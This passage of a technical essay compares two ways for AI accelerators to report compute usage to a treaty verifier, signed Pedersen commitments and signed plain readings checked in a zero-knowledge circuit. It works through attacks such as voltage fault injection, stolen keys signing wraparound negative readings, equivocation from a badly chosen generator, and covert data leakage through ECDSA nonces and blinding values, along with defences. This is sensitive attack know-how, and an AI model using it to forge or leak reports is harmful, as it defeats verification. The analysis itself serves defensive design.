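Deliberate faults are more worrying. A well-timed drop in voltage can make a processor skip a step. If it skips v·G, the chip is left with r·H, a valid commitment to zero, and signs it. An attacker can also interfere while a chip copies a plain reading into its record, but the copying takes only a few instructions, whereas a commitment takes milliseconds. The chip could make every commitment twice and compare the results. OpenTitan's unit also counts the instructions it executes, so the main processor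 can detect missing ones.

Signed commitments also complicate certification. FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, has approved algorithms and tests for SHA-2, ECDSA and ML-DSA, but not for Pedersen commitments. A manufacturer could still include them, but the certificate wouldn't cover them. A treaty partner would also want its own experts to read the code. The extra code is probably short, but it runs beside the signing key, so reviewers have to confirm both that it calculates correctly and that it can't misuse the key.

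A delay in this work can hold up a very valuable AI chip. Baker and colleagues point out that tightening the security features may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid. The plain design's main advantage is a lower risk of such delays, but only if it uses standard algorithms. A signature scheme that is easier to prove in a circuit would save the operator work, but it would put unfamiliar cryptography back into the chip.

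### What today's accelerators sign with

NVIDIA lists ECDSA on P-384, with the hash function SHA-384, for the roots of trust in its network switch systems. An earlier version of the documentation (NVIDIA 2025, last updated in December) gives this as the only supported combination. Each H100 has its own elliptic-curve key pair, and NVIDIA's GPUs probably use P-384 too.

AMD advertises similar features for its Instinct MI350 accelerators, including secure updates and an identity based on DICE, which derives a device's keys from its firmware and a built-in secret. It is less clear which signature scheme the accelerators use.

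P-384 is slightly inconvenient for the plain design because the working circuits are for P-256 and SHA-256. The operator would need new circuits, or the chip would need a second key on P-256. Otherwise the signing part is nearly ready. Caliptra has an interface for signing on behalf of other parts of the same chip, according to CHIPS Alliance, and a usage counter would need little more.

The move to post-quantum signatures has started but is far from complete. A presentation at Future of Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, warned device makers that deadlines were approaching fast under CNSA 2.0, the US government's list of algorithms for national security systems. Caliptra already has an ML-DSA engine beside its elliptic-curve one, and OpenTitan is adding post-quantum features. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* reports that such extensions speed up the new algorithms six-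 to ninefold and enlarge the full OpenTitan core by less than 2 per cent. An NVIDIA certificate for network adapters, reproduced on an IETF wiki, still uses the elliptic curve P-384 and is valid until the end of 2039.

Once a chip signs with ML-DSA, it may need an elliptic-curve engine only for commitments. The plain design could then drop the engine, while the commitment design would have to keep and protect it. A quantum computer would also make those commitments unsafe.

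### Firmware for chips already sold

A firmware update could probably add the cryptography to existing GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes small processors in the GPU whose firmware must carry a trusted signature. Some of this firmware comes with the driver and loads at start-up. NVIDIA already requires minimum firmware versions for a confidential-computing mode on its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Even without a dedicated engine, a small processor should need only milliseconds to compute a commitment, and reports are due only once a day.

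Only NVIDIA could issue such an update, and it wouldn't help with older chips. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, describes attestation on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, as more of a proof of concept.

The main obstacle to either design is that the H100 lacks a reliable usage counter. In confidential mode, the hardware disables all performance counters because they could reveal something about the workload. Outside that mode, the operator can reset them. New firmware might make the chip sign a usage figure or a commitment to one, but a verifier would have little reason to trust either.

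The signing routine would also have to change. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, whereas a usage report is due every period. NVIDIA seems to be moving towards wider use of attestation. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, it planned to cover attestation for Fleet Intelligence and "out-of-band" attestation, which uses a separate management link.

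Manufacturers of future chips could build in the secure counter, connect it to a programmable root of trust by a path that the host can't interfere with, and start with signed plain readings. If the verifier turned out to need commitments, a firmware update could add them.

### What stays for the chip's life

NVIDIA burns a permanent secret into each GPU's fuses. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* explains that the GPU derives the key that signs attestation reports from this secret and certain firmware measurements. A change to that firmware therefore produces a new key, and the GPU's permanent identity key signs a certificate for it. A verifier that relied on such keys would have to update its list of keys after some firmware updates, but it would also learn which firmware had signed each reading.

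Engineers can't change code in read-only memory. Before OpenTitan's developers burned the signature-checking code for their secure boot into the chip, they worked with outside researchers to prove mathematically that it was correct. Commitment code would be better in firmware, where engineers can still repair it.

Caliptra's engine handles only the P-384 curve, while OpenTitan's can load a program for another curve. A fleet with chips from several manufacturers may therefore produce commitments on different curves. These can't be multiplied together, so the operator would have to prove a statement that spans two groups. With signed plain readings, the circuit would need a second kind of signature check, but the readings are ordinary numbers and can still be added together.

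The chip can store G and H in firmware. Designers would normally derive H by hashing a public phrase, so that nobody knows which multiple of G it is. But a firmware update could secretly replace H with a point for which the manufacturer knows this multiple, so the verifier should check which firmware version made each commitment.

The message format can change too, if every report includes a version number and its unit. If new chips count in units of 10^12 FLOP and old ones in units of 10^9, the verifier can raise the new chips' commitments to the power 1,000 before multiplying. With plain readings, the circuit can multiply the new chips' readings by 1,000. A new message layout requires a new circuit in the plain design, but in the commitment design the verifier's ordinary software can read it.

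If the hardware counts all operations together, a firmware update can't later separate 8-bit operations from 16-bit ones, even if a new treaty gives them different weights. Extra counters take up little chip area and would be worth including from the start.

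## Whether the proved total comes from genuine chip readings

A range proof shows that the number inside a commitment is small enough, but not where the number came from. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* describes two ways to show this. The source of the data can sign the commitment, or it can sign the value and blinding value that open it. The paper argues for the signed commitment because the AI agent that passes on the proof then never handles the value. An operator receives its chips' readings in both designs, so that reason doesn't apply here, and the choice depends more on how each design can fail.

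### From the counter to the accepted proof

The table lists what has to hold at each step between the chip's arithmetic units and the verifier's decision.

| Step | Signed commitments | Signed plain readings |
|---|---|---|
| The counter counts every operation | Secure hardware | Secure hardware |
| The chip signs what the counter shows | Correct calculation of g^v · h^r | Correct copying of v into the record |
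| The signature comes from a listed chip | A secret key, and the verifier's signature software | A secret key, and the circuit |
| Each chip and period counts once | The verifier reads the labels | The circuit compares the labels |
| The readings add up to T | Multiplication by the verifier, soundly chosen g and h, and a bound on every reading | Addition in the circuit |
| T is below L | A range proof | A range check in the same circuit |

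When chips sign commitments, the verifier does much of the checking itself, on data it can see and keep. If they sign plain readings instead, everything after the signature happens in the circuit, and the verifier sees only that the proof is valid.

Backes and colleagues define the security of such schemes as a game. The attacker may ask the source to authenticate any values, each under its own label, and then submits a proof. It wins if the verifier accepts a proof that uses a label for which the source authenticated nothing, or a proof of a false statement about values that the source did authenticate. An operator would cheat in the first way by making up a reading for a chip that never reported, and in the second by submitting a proof that genuine readings totaling 1.4 × 10^13 add up to less than 10^13.

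With signed commitments, the verifier checks for the chip's signature and so rejects made-up readings. To prove a false statement about genuine readings, the operator would have to open the product of the commitments as a different total or break the range proof. With signed readings, the circuit has to prevent both kinds of cheating.

The game has two rules that a real chip must also satisfy. The source must not authenticate a second value under the same label, since an attacker could then choose between the two values. The source's key must also stay secret. If an operator steals a chip's key and signs a false reading with it, both designs will accept the reading as authenticated.

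### What the signature has to cover

Suppose a chip does 1 million units of work on Sunday and 80 million on Monday. If its signature covered only the reading, or only the commitment, the operator could submit Sunday's report for both days and declare 2 million units instead of 81 million. The signatures would be valid, and the submitted readings would add up to the declared total.

The signed data must therefore include the period. In the billing scheme of Jawurek and colleagues, the meter numbers its time slots from a fixed starting point, so no number repeats in a later month.

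Tying each report to a specific chip prevents the operator from submitting an idle chip's report in place of a busy chip's. When the verifier checks signatures in the clear, each chip's key already identifies it. When a circuit checks them instead, the signatures are hidden from the verifier. If the circuit checked only that each key was on the agreed list, the operator could use one idle chip's record to fill all 10,000 slots for that day.

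A sequence number can show that the operator has left out a report. If the operator restarts a chip at noon and the chip begins a new count, it may sign two reports for the same day, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. The operator could then submit only the one with the lower count. If each report's number is one higher than the last, and the chip retains the latest number through a power cut, the missing report leaves a gap in the sequence. Four bytes are enough for this number, and in both designs the signed data would still fit in one SHA-256 block.

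Designers do forget such checks. In a 2023 audit of a circuit that verifies ECDSA signatures, the security firm Electisec found that the circuit didn't check which message the user had signed. Anyone who had an old signature from a member of a group could use it to prove membership. A usage circuit with the same mistake would accept signed readings from last year's lowest-usage day for every time slot.

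Private statistics systems handle replay differently. *DAP* (Geoghegan, 2026), a draft IETF protocol for adding up measurements from many devices, gives each report a random ID, and the servers store these IDs to reject repeats. A verifier of AI chips doesn't need random IDs because it knows in advance which chips should report and when.

The proof also has to apply to a particular month. With signed commitments this happens automatically, because May's commitments have a different product from April's and the old range proof won't verify against it. With plain readings, the list of keys and the limit may be the same every month, so the verifier must supply the month as a public input to the circuit. Otherwise the operator could send the same proof twice. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* goes further and ties each proof to a fresh random number from the verifier.

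### One stolen key and a negative reading

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss chips that report their location and say the main security issue is protecting the chip's private key. An operator with the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. For usage reports, the damage from a stolen key depends on the design.

Suppose the example fleet did 1.4 × 10^13 units of work, 40 per cent over the limit, and the operator has extracted one chip's key. The operator replaces one of that chip's daily reports with a signed commitment to q − 5 × 10^12, which acts as a reading of −5 × 10^12 because the arithmetic wraps around at q. The product of all 300,000 commitments then hides a total of 9 × 10^12, which is under the limit. The operator can give a valid range proof for that total, every signature is valid, and there is exactly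 one commitment for each chip and period.

The toy group shows the same effect. The commitments 12 and 6 hide readings of 3 and 4. The operator uses a third chip's key to sign a commitment to 6, which is the same as −5 when numbers wrap around at 11. With a blinding value of 1, this commitment is 2^6 · 3^1 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 23. The product of the three commitments, 12 · 6 · 8, leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2^2 · 3^8. The product is therefore a commitment to a total of 2 with a blinding value of 8, although the first two chips alone did 7 units of work.

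Using another kind of additive commitment wouldn't prevent wraparound. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) points out that every additive scheme with a finite number of possible commitments wraps around.

The remedy is to require a range proof that each reading lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1. The number q − 5 × 10^12 has about 77 digits, so it would fail. With a stolen key, the operator could at most report zero, which hides only that chip's work. A chip running at full capacity does 2.6 × 10^9 units in a month, so the operator would need the keys of at least 1,544 chips to bring the declared total below the limit.

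The lower bound matters more than the upper bound, because a reading that is too high only raises the total. The upper bound only needs to keep the sum from wrapping around, and 2^64 is easily low enough for that.

The basic commitment protocol, with its single range proof for the total, is therefore safe only if nobody extracts even one key. Spot checks are a poor substitute for a range proof on every commitment. A verifier that asked the operator to open 300 of the 300,000 commitments would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking the negative one. Adding 300,000 range proofs removes much of the design's simplicity, and any fair comparison with signature checks in a circuit should include their overhead.

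Plain readings get this protection from their format. The circuit already takes in the record as bits for hashing, forces each bit to be 0 or 1, and combines 64 of them into the reading. An operator with a stolen key can sign any eight bytes, but those bytes can't represent a number below zero.

A circuit that only adds values can still prove a false total. *Summa*, a system that lets a cryptocurrency exchange prove how much it owes its customers, handles balances as numbers modulo a prime. An exchange could invent customers with negative balances to make its debts look smaller, so the circuit needs an explicit range check on every balance.

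### The same attack on digital money and private statistics

The attack has been familiar for years in digital money. Maxwell, in *Confidential Transactions*, hides the amounts in Bitcoin-like payments in Pedersen commitments. Other users can still check that no money appears from nowhere, because the amounts going in minus the amounts coming out must be a commitment to zero. But somebody could put in two coins and take out −5 and 7:

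(1 + 1) − (−5 + 7) = 0

They would throw away the −5 and keep the 7, for a profit of five coins. Maxwell prevents this by requiring a proof that every output amount is in a range that can't wrap around, such as 0 to 2^64 − 1. A payment with only one hidden output doesn't need this proof, because that output can't be negative if the inputs weren't. A fleet total does need it for every reading, because any of the 300,000 could be negative.

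*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) solves the same problem for statistics from phones. Each phone splits its answer into random shares that add up to the answer and sends one share to each of several servers. The servers can add up everyone's answers without seeing any of them, but a server also can't tell from its share whether an answer is valid. On a yes-or-no question, where each answer should be 0 or 1, a single phone could submit a million and ruin the result. Each phone therefore has to attach a proof that its answer is valid.

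Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if dishonest participants can change the result only by misreporting their own data. A fleet total meets that standard if and only if every reading has a range proof. Robustness is limited because, as Geoghegan explains, a report can be valid without being correct. A user who spent 30 seconds on a task can claim 60, but not a million or −20.

In both of these systems, the person with a motive to cheat writes the number, so they can attack without stealing anything. An operator of AI chips would first have to extract a key or make a chip commit to the wrong number, for instance through an engine that confuses C with −C. The range proofs are therefore a second line of defence for chips, but they still seem worth having because the operator has thousands of chips to practise on and needs to succeed with only one.

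### Opening one commitment as two totals

An operator could also cheat without touching a chip if it knew which power of g equals h. In the toy group, h = g^8, so every commitment g^v · h^r equals g^(v + 8r).

The product of the two toy commitments was 3, which hid a total of 7 with a blinding value of 7. The exponent is 7 + 8 × 7 = 63, which is 8 when numbers wrap around at 11. A total of 0 with a blinding value of 1 also gives 0 + 8 × 1 = 8. Anyone who knows the multiplier 8 can therefore present the same product as proof that the chips did nothing.

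Cryptographers call this equivocation. Range proofs for the individual readings don't prevent it, because the operator can open each of those commitments to a different value too. The signatures remain valid because the commitments the chips signed haven't changed.

A similar problem arose in an internet voting system from Swiss Post and the company Scytl, whose code Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) examined in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. A series of servers shuffled the encrypted votes, and each server proved that it hadn't changed any. The proofs relied on a form of Pedersen commitment with many generators. The program produced each generator by raising a known number to a random power, and that power was the secret nobody was supposed to know. The system was secure only if the program then erased the power from memory.

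Lewis and colleagues altered votes and still produced sample proofs that passed verification. They saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw. The voting system had a formal security proof, but it assumed that the shuffle proofs were sound. *How not to prove your election outcome*, a later paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, traces this and another failure in the system to mistakes in implementing cryptographic components.

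The remedy is to derive the generators by hashing public data, so everyone can see that nobody knows which power of one generator gives the other. Maxwell hashes the curve's standard generator to get the second generator, and Celi and colleagues require both to come from fixed public strings. Lewis and colleagues add that every verifier must repeat the derivation. For AI chips, both sides could derive the generators once, before any chip leaves the factory.

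If the verifier picked h itself and kept the power secret, the proof would do little to convince a second country, which could suspect the verifier of sharing the power with an ally. The choice would still protect the verifier from the operator, and the readings would stay hidden as long as h was a proper element of the group. If h were 1, the blinding value would have no effect and the verifier could find each reading by guessing.

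### What a quantum computer would change

A single calculation on a large quantum computer would affect every fleet that used the same g and h, for as long as the chips kept using them, however carefully people had chosen the pair. Proofs that the verifier accepted before anyone had such a computer would keep their value, but later proofs about old commitments would not.

If chips sign plain readings with ECDSA, a quantum computer could work out their private keys from the public ones. That takes a separate calculation for each chip, and each stolen key would let the operator hide only one chip's work. In the example, the operator would have to run the calculation at least 1,544 times to get under the limit.

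A new signature scheme would protect the plain design against quantum computers, but chips that sign commitments would also need a replacement for Pedersen commitments. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) uses commitments that can be added together and are designed to resist quantum computers. Their sums also wrap around, so the protocol needs a range proof to show that a bank's balance after a payment isn't negative.

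### When the circuit is wrong

So far plain readings look safer, because one stolen key does less harm and there is no h to choose badly. But they depend on a large circuit, and a single missing constraint can let an operator prove a false total without stealing any keys.

In a small example from the firm zkSecurity, a circuit is supposed to check that two numbers, x and y, are equal. It calculates a value that is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't, but the programmer forgot the line that requires this value to be 1, so the circuit accepts x = 42 and y = 24. If a usage circuit evaluated the signature equation but didn't require its two sides to be equal, it would accept any readings the operator invented.

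This has happened in Circom-Pairing, a library for checking signatures. Its developers left range checks out of the core parts to save constraints, and relied on whoever used those parts to add them. The security firm Veridise found a critical bug in the library's own signature check, which calculated the comparisons but never enforced the results.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes the general form of such bugs, in which the prover can replace the intended hidden values with others that the circuit still accepts. Signature circuits give the prover many chances to do this because the prover supplies many intermediate results as hints, such as the quotients and remainders in the curve arithmetic.

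Even careful circuit code may not prevent false proofs, because the tools that turn a programmer's code into a circuit can have bugs. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four sets of these tools by feeding in false hidden values and checking whether they were accepted. It found 13 bugs, seven of which could cause a false statement to be accepted. One of the seven was in gnark, a popular library, and affected the multiplication of curve points, which makes up most of an ECDSA check. The developers fixed six of the seven.

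Automated checking helps only partly. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) examined six tools and surveyed 48 practitioners. The tools found some missing constraints in small pieces of code but did worse on whole projects, and formal verification mostly covered isolated parts.

Ordinary signature software has bugs too. Anthropic's 2026 bug report *ANT-2026-7R9KHDAS · cloudflare/circl* describes a flaw in a library from the internet company Cloudflare. In one configuration of the BLS signature scheme, the library accepted a fixed string, one byte followed by 47 zeros, as a valid signature on any message.

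A verifier that checks signatures in the clear is more likely to notice such a forgery, because it keeps all 300,000 signatures and can look for odd ones or recheck them with a second program from another supplier. A verifier that sees only the proof can't tell a false proof from a faulty circuit apart from a true one.

On the other hand, it is easier to recover from a faulty circuit than from a badly chosen h. If the operator has to keep its signed records, the verifier can demand new proofs for past months from a corrected circuit. An operator that had invented its readings couldn't produce these proofs. But if somebody knows which power of g equals h, the old commitments no longer fix any total, and new software can't repair them.

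The commitment design is probably still the easier one to get right. Its main weaknesses are missing range proofs and a badly chosen h. These are well known, and both sides can check for them before the scheme starts. The range proofs could also contain mistakes, but they need far less code than a circuit for SHA-256 and ECDSA.

### False counts and missing chips

Neither design can detect a counter that miscounts. If the counter misses every tenth operation, whether through a design error, sabotage or damage, the chip will sign a reading that is 10 per cent too low and the proof will still be valid. A true total of 1.1 × 10^13 would appear as 9.9 × 10^12, just under the limit. Range proofs don't help, because the false readings are plausible. Power meters might reveal a large error but probably not one of this size.

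The counter also has to cover every route to the chip's arithmetic units. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* points out that a proof requirement in software is useless if an agent can reach the protected action some other way. A chip's proof would be equally useless if a debugging mode could run calculations without counting them.

A chip that isn't on the agreed list adds nothing to the proved total in either design. The example operator could exceed the limit with about 360 undeclared chips running at full capacity. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count them at the factory or in declared data centres, then use cameras to make sure none leave. The proof has to rely on the resulting register and on a procedure for revoking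 stolen keys.

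## What the verifier learns and what a chip could leak

The readings stay secret in both designs, but the verifier learns more about the fleet when it checks signatures in the clear. To check them, it needs the chips' public keys, and each signature comes with a label that gives the chip and the period. If a circuit checks the signatures instead, it can take the keys, labels and signatures as hidden inputs.

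| What the verifier sees | Signed commitments | Signed readings, known list of chips | Signed readings, hidden list of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips' public keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| The number of chips | Yes | Yes | Only an upper limit |
| Which reports are missing | Yes | No | No |
| Restarts that produce an extra report | Yes | No | No |
| The signatures | Yes | No | No |
| Individual readings | No | No | No |

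A commitment therefore takes the signature check out of the circuit only if the verifier is allowed to know the chips' public keys. This is probably acceptable for a registered commercial fleet, because the verifier needs a list of chips anyway and a public key is a random-looking number that doesn't show where a chip is or what it is doing. The timing of the reports reveals nothing either, because idle chips report as often as busy ones and the operator can send all the reports together at the end of the month.

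The verifier can still see irregular events. If 800 chips fail to report on the same day, they probably share a building or a power supply. If a thousand chips restart on the same afternoon and each signs an extra report, they may have been working on the same job. An operator that wants to hide the layout of its data centres would have to make such events rare or accept the leak.

### Hiding the fleet itself

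A military operator may want to conceal even the number of its chips, because that number shows how much computing it could do. With signed readings, this is possible if both sides trust somebody, such as a team of inspectors, to know the list:

1. The inspectors collect the chips' public keys and add dummy entries until the list reaches an agreed length, say 20,000.
2. They sign a salted hash of the list and give the hash to the verifier. The operator gets the list and the salt.
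3. The circuit takes the list and the salt as hidden inputs and checks that they match the signed hash.
4. It has slots for 20,000 chips, and each dummy entry adds zero to the total.

Hashing the list takes about 20,000 SHA-256 blocks, which is little work compared with checking the signatures. The dummy slots add more work than the hashing because they increase the circuit from 300,000 slots to 600,000, which roughly doubles the work of producing the proof.

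The verifier gives up some control in return. If it finds a chip in a warehouse, it can't look up the key and has to ask the operator to prove that the key is on the list. Stolen keys are also harder to trace. Frigo and shelat point out that anonymous credentials have this problem, because someone who sees a copied credential being used can't tell which credential to revoke.

### A blinding value used twice

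A Pedersen commitment hides its reading perfectly only if the blinding value r is random and new for each commitment. A verifier that can predict r can search for the reading, just as it could search for the total if it knew R. The search takes about 20,000 steps with the same shortcut, because there are at most 8.64 × 10^7 possible daily readings.

Using the same r twice is nearly as bad. In the toy group, where g = 2, h = 3 and arithmetic is modulo 23, a reading of 3 with blinding value 5 has the commitment 12. If the chip uses 5 again for the next day's reading of 7, the new commitment is 2^7 · 3^5 = 31,104, which is 8 modulo 23.

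The verifier divides 8 by 12. Dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 2 here, because 12 × 2 = 24 leaves 1, so the result is 16, or 2^4. The blinding values have cancelled out, and the verifier knows that the chip did 4 units more on the second day. (In such a small group it could also have done 7 fewer, because numbers wrap around at 11. A full-sized group leaves no such doubt.)

The difference alone doesn't reveal either reading. But if the operator opens the first commitment for a spot check, the verifier learns that r is 5 and can open the second one too. If a chip used the same r for a whole month, the verifier could see how its work rose and fell from day to day, and a single spot check would reveal all 30 readings.

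A chip could reuse a blinding value, r, by accident. In Microsoft's guide for meters, r depends only on the shared key and the time slot. An AI chip that restarted at noon and signed two reports for the same day would therefore use the same r in both. Designers can avoid this by also deriving r from the sequence number and by giving every chip a different key.

### Overlapping totals

Some leaks come from the results rather than the cryptography. Suppose an operator tells one regulator that its 10,000 chips did 9.1 × 10^12 units of work in a month, and tells another that the 8,000 chips in its civilian data centres did 7.6 × 10^12. Anyone with both figures can subtract them to learn that the other 2,000 chips did 1.5 × 10^12 units, or about 29 per cent of their maximum.

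Both designs have this problem because both prove true totals. The groups can also overlap in time. A verifier can subtract a 30-day total that starts on 1 June from one that starts on 2 June to learn how much the fleet's work on 1 July differed from its work on 1 June.

Keeping T secret helps only if the verifier can't choose the limit freely. A verifier that may ask "Is the total below 5 × 10^12?" can then ask about a higher or lower limit, and each answer halves the remaining range. After 44 questions it would know T exactly. The two sides should therefore agree on the groups, periods and limits before measuring starts. With signed commitments, the verifier can multiply any subset of them, but it learns nothing from the product until the operator proves something about it.

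### Messages in the signatures

The operator may also distrust the chip's maker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a well-resourced attacker could compromise monitoring hardware for AI and perhaps leak sensitive information. A usage report would be a convenient way to leak it, because the operator is obliged to send the report.

Inspecting the chips is unlikely to settle the matter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture. The survey concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

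This problem arose in arms control during the Cold War. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol that the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States couldn't forge. But such signatures could also carry hidden bits, and ten are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes the concern as one country's equipment smuggling forbidden information past the other country's monitors.

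(Some of the history is uncertain. The only source that ScienceBlogs (2018) could find was an account Simmons wrote about 20 years later, and one of the blog's readers doubted that the treaty in question required any cuts to Minuteman missiles.)

Simmons called these hidden routes subliminal channels. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, he describes how a sender can give up some of the bits that authenticate a message and use them to hide a second message for a chosen receiver.

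ECDSA leaves plenty of room for this because every signature depends on a random number k, called the nonce. A rigged chip can use an encrypted message as its nonce. A maker that kept a copy of the chip's private key d can then recover the message from the signature, since

k = (e + x·d)/s.

In the toy signature from earlier, with e = 5, x = 10, s = 12 and d = 3, this gives 35/12, which equals 4 modulo 13 and matches the nonce the chip used. On a real curve, each signature can carry almost 256 bits, which fits Simmons's figure of a couple of hundred bits for popular schemes.

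The example fleet's 300,000 signatures could therefore carry up to 9.6 MB a month. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte AI model would take more than 8,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in one or two signatures. Signing once a month instead of once a day would reduce the capacity to 320 KB a month, but chips could still leak data.

Blinding values offer a smaller channel. The verifier sees only the commitment C, so the chip has to try different values of r until the last bits of C match the next piece of the message. Choosing 8 bits takes about 256 attempts and choosing 20 takes about a million, which is feasible for a chip that reports once a day. *Overview of anti-covert-channel signing techniques* (Wuille, 2020) describes the same trick for nonces, where it is known as grinding. If the chip encrypts the message first, the chosen bits look random to everyone except the receiver.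 Chips that sign salted hashes can leak data the same way by grinding the salt.

### Blinding values that the operator can check

The operator's server already sits between the chips and the verifier, so it can act as a reverse firewall (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*). A reverse firewall protects a machine's owner from the machine by changing outgoing messages so that they can't carry secrets. It must not break a working protocol, and it needs no access to the machine's own secrets.

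One way to build such a firewall is to mix fresh randomness into each message, but the operator's server can't do this to a signed commitment without invalidating the signature. The alternative is to leave the chip nothing to choose by having it derive r from a key it shares with the operator, as Rial and Danezis's meters do. The operator's server can then recompute every commitment and forward a report only if the result matches what the chip signed.

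Only one value of r will pass the check, so the chip can't search for one that suits its message. Salted hashes allow the same check.

It matters that the operator generates the key. Microsoft's guide also allows the meter to generate it, but a rigged chip could then use a key its maker had chosen in advance. Every commitment would still pass the operator's check, but the maker could read them all.

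The operator can't recompute the reading, so a rigged chip could hide a few bits in the last digits. Only someone who sees the reading could find those bits, so the chip could leak them only through spot checks.

### Why nonces are different

A standard method, RFC 6979, removes the randomness from ECDSA by deriving k from the private key and the message. But the operator doesn't have the private key, so it can't repeat the calculation.

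Nor can the chip reveal k. As the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *ECDSA* (2020), anyone who learns the nonce of a signature can immediately recover the private key. In the toy signature, an operator that knew k = 4 would calculate

d = (s·k − e)/x = (12 × 4 − 5)/10,

which is 3 modulo 13. It could then sign any reading it liked. The key behind the blinding values is safe to share because it unlocks only readings that the operator already has.

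Without knowing the nonce k, the operator can't tell whether it was rigged. A signature gives one equation with two unknowns, the private key and k, as Poelstra (2023) notes in *Anti-Exfiltration for EC Signatures*. Wuille describes a simple attack in which the device computes k by hashing the message with a secret it shares with an outsider. The signature looks normal, but the outsider can also compute k and needs only that one signature to find the private key. A maker could use this attack to forge reports that make the operator appear to have broken the limit.

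Testing a few chips gives only limited protection. An operator could load a known private key into a test chip and compare its signatures with those that RFC 6979 prescribes, but a rigged chip might follow the standard during the test and deviate from it later. Designers may also want to add randomness to the nonce to protect against attacks that measure the chip's power use, and Wuille points out that this makes the comparison impossible.

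### A nonce from both sides

Hardware wallets, small devices that sign bitcoin payments, have the same weakness. The wallet maker BitBox warns that a rigged wallet could leak a 12-word recovery phrase in two signatures and a 24-word phrase in four. Anyone who has the phrase can recreate all of the wallet's keys.

The protocol that Poelstra and Nick describe in *Anti-Exfil* makes the wallet and the owner's computer choose the nonce together. For an AI chip, it would work like this:

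1. The operator's server picks a random number b and sends the chip a hash of it.
2. The chip picks a number k₀ and sends back the point K₀ = k₀·G.
3. The server reveals b, and the chip checks it against the hash.
4. The chip signs with the nonce k = k₀ + hash(K₀, b).
5. The server checks that the signature matches the point K₀ + hash(K₀, b)·G, and only then sends it on.

The chip can't steer the final nonce because it has to send K₀ before it sees b. The server can check the result without learning k₀, so it can't work out the private key.

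The hash in the first step protects the chip. Without it, the server could make the chip sign the same report several times with one k₀ and different values of b, then solve the resulting equations for the private key. Wallet designers worry about this in case malware infects the owner's computer, but chip designers would have to assume that the operator will try it. A mistake in this exchange could therefore do more harm than the channel that the exchange closes.

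Cankaya and colleagues propose another way for the two sides to share the choice. Their gateway would substitute random numbers for values that a sender can choose freely in a data centre's network traffic, such as port numbers and session IDs. Either side could hide messages in numbers it chose alone, so each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.

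*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence about speed. It is a joint signing protocol for the small USB devices that people use as a second factor after a password. It needed new firmware but no new hardware, and it raised the token's time per login from 23 to 57 milliseconds. The output is an ordinary ECDSA signature, so using the protocol in AI chips would not require changes to the verifier's software or the operator's circuit.

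They also considered loading one secret into both the token and the user's browser, so that the browser could recompute everything. They rejected this because an attacker who broke into the browser would get all of the token's secrets. The objection is even stronger in compute governance, where the operator is the likely attacker.

Signature schemes such as BLS avoid the problem because each message has only one valid signature under a given key, but current accelerators don't appear to use them. Standards for joint signing are still at an early stage. Bitcoin Optech's *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists draft proposals for ECDSA and Schnorr signatures in 2026.

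### Failures as messages

A chip that can't choose its nonce can still leak data by refusing to sign. If it can compute the signature in advance, it can report an error whenever the result doesn't fit the data it is leaking. Poelstra and Nick estimate that leaking a wallet's key this way would take at least 40 or so failures that the user would notice. Retrying with the same b is safe, but a new b would give the chip another chance at a suitable nonce.

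A large fleet has more real failures among which a rigged chip could hide deliberate ones. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of about one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, taken from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, the example fleet would have about 144 failures a month. If every failure led to a missing report and a rigged chip could choose the day, the dates alone could carry about 700 bits, enough for two encryption keys. The operator could investigate chips that fail unusually often, but it couldn't easily tell a deliberate failure from a real one.

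### Keeping the signatures at home

With in-circuit verification, the operator never releases the signatures. A rigged chip can hide data in its nonces, but that data reaches only the operator's server. The randomness in the proof comes from the operator's own computers, and the proof hides which reports are missing, so the dates of failures can't leak data to the verifier either. The chip needs no joint signing protocol, which gives the operator one less interface to attack.

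This works only if the proof hides every part of the signature. In the draft by Celi and colleagues, the proof hides a phone's public key but reveals the point K = k·G, so a device could try different values of the nonce k until K contained a message. The operator also has to trust its proving software, since a rigged program could hide data in the proof's random values. But the operator can inspect that software, replace it or write its own, which it can't do with a chip.

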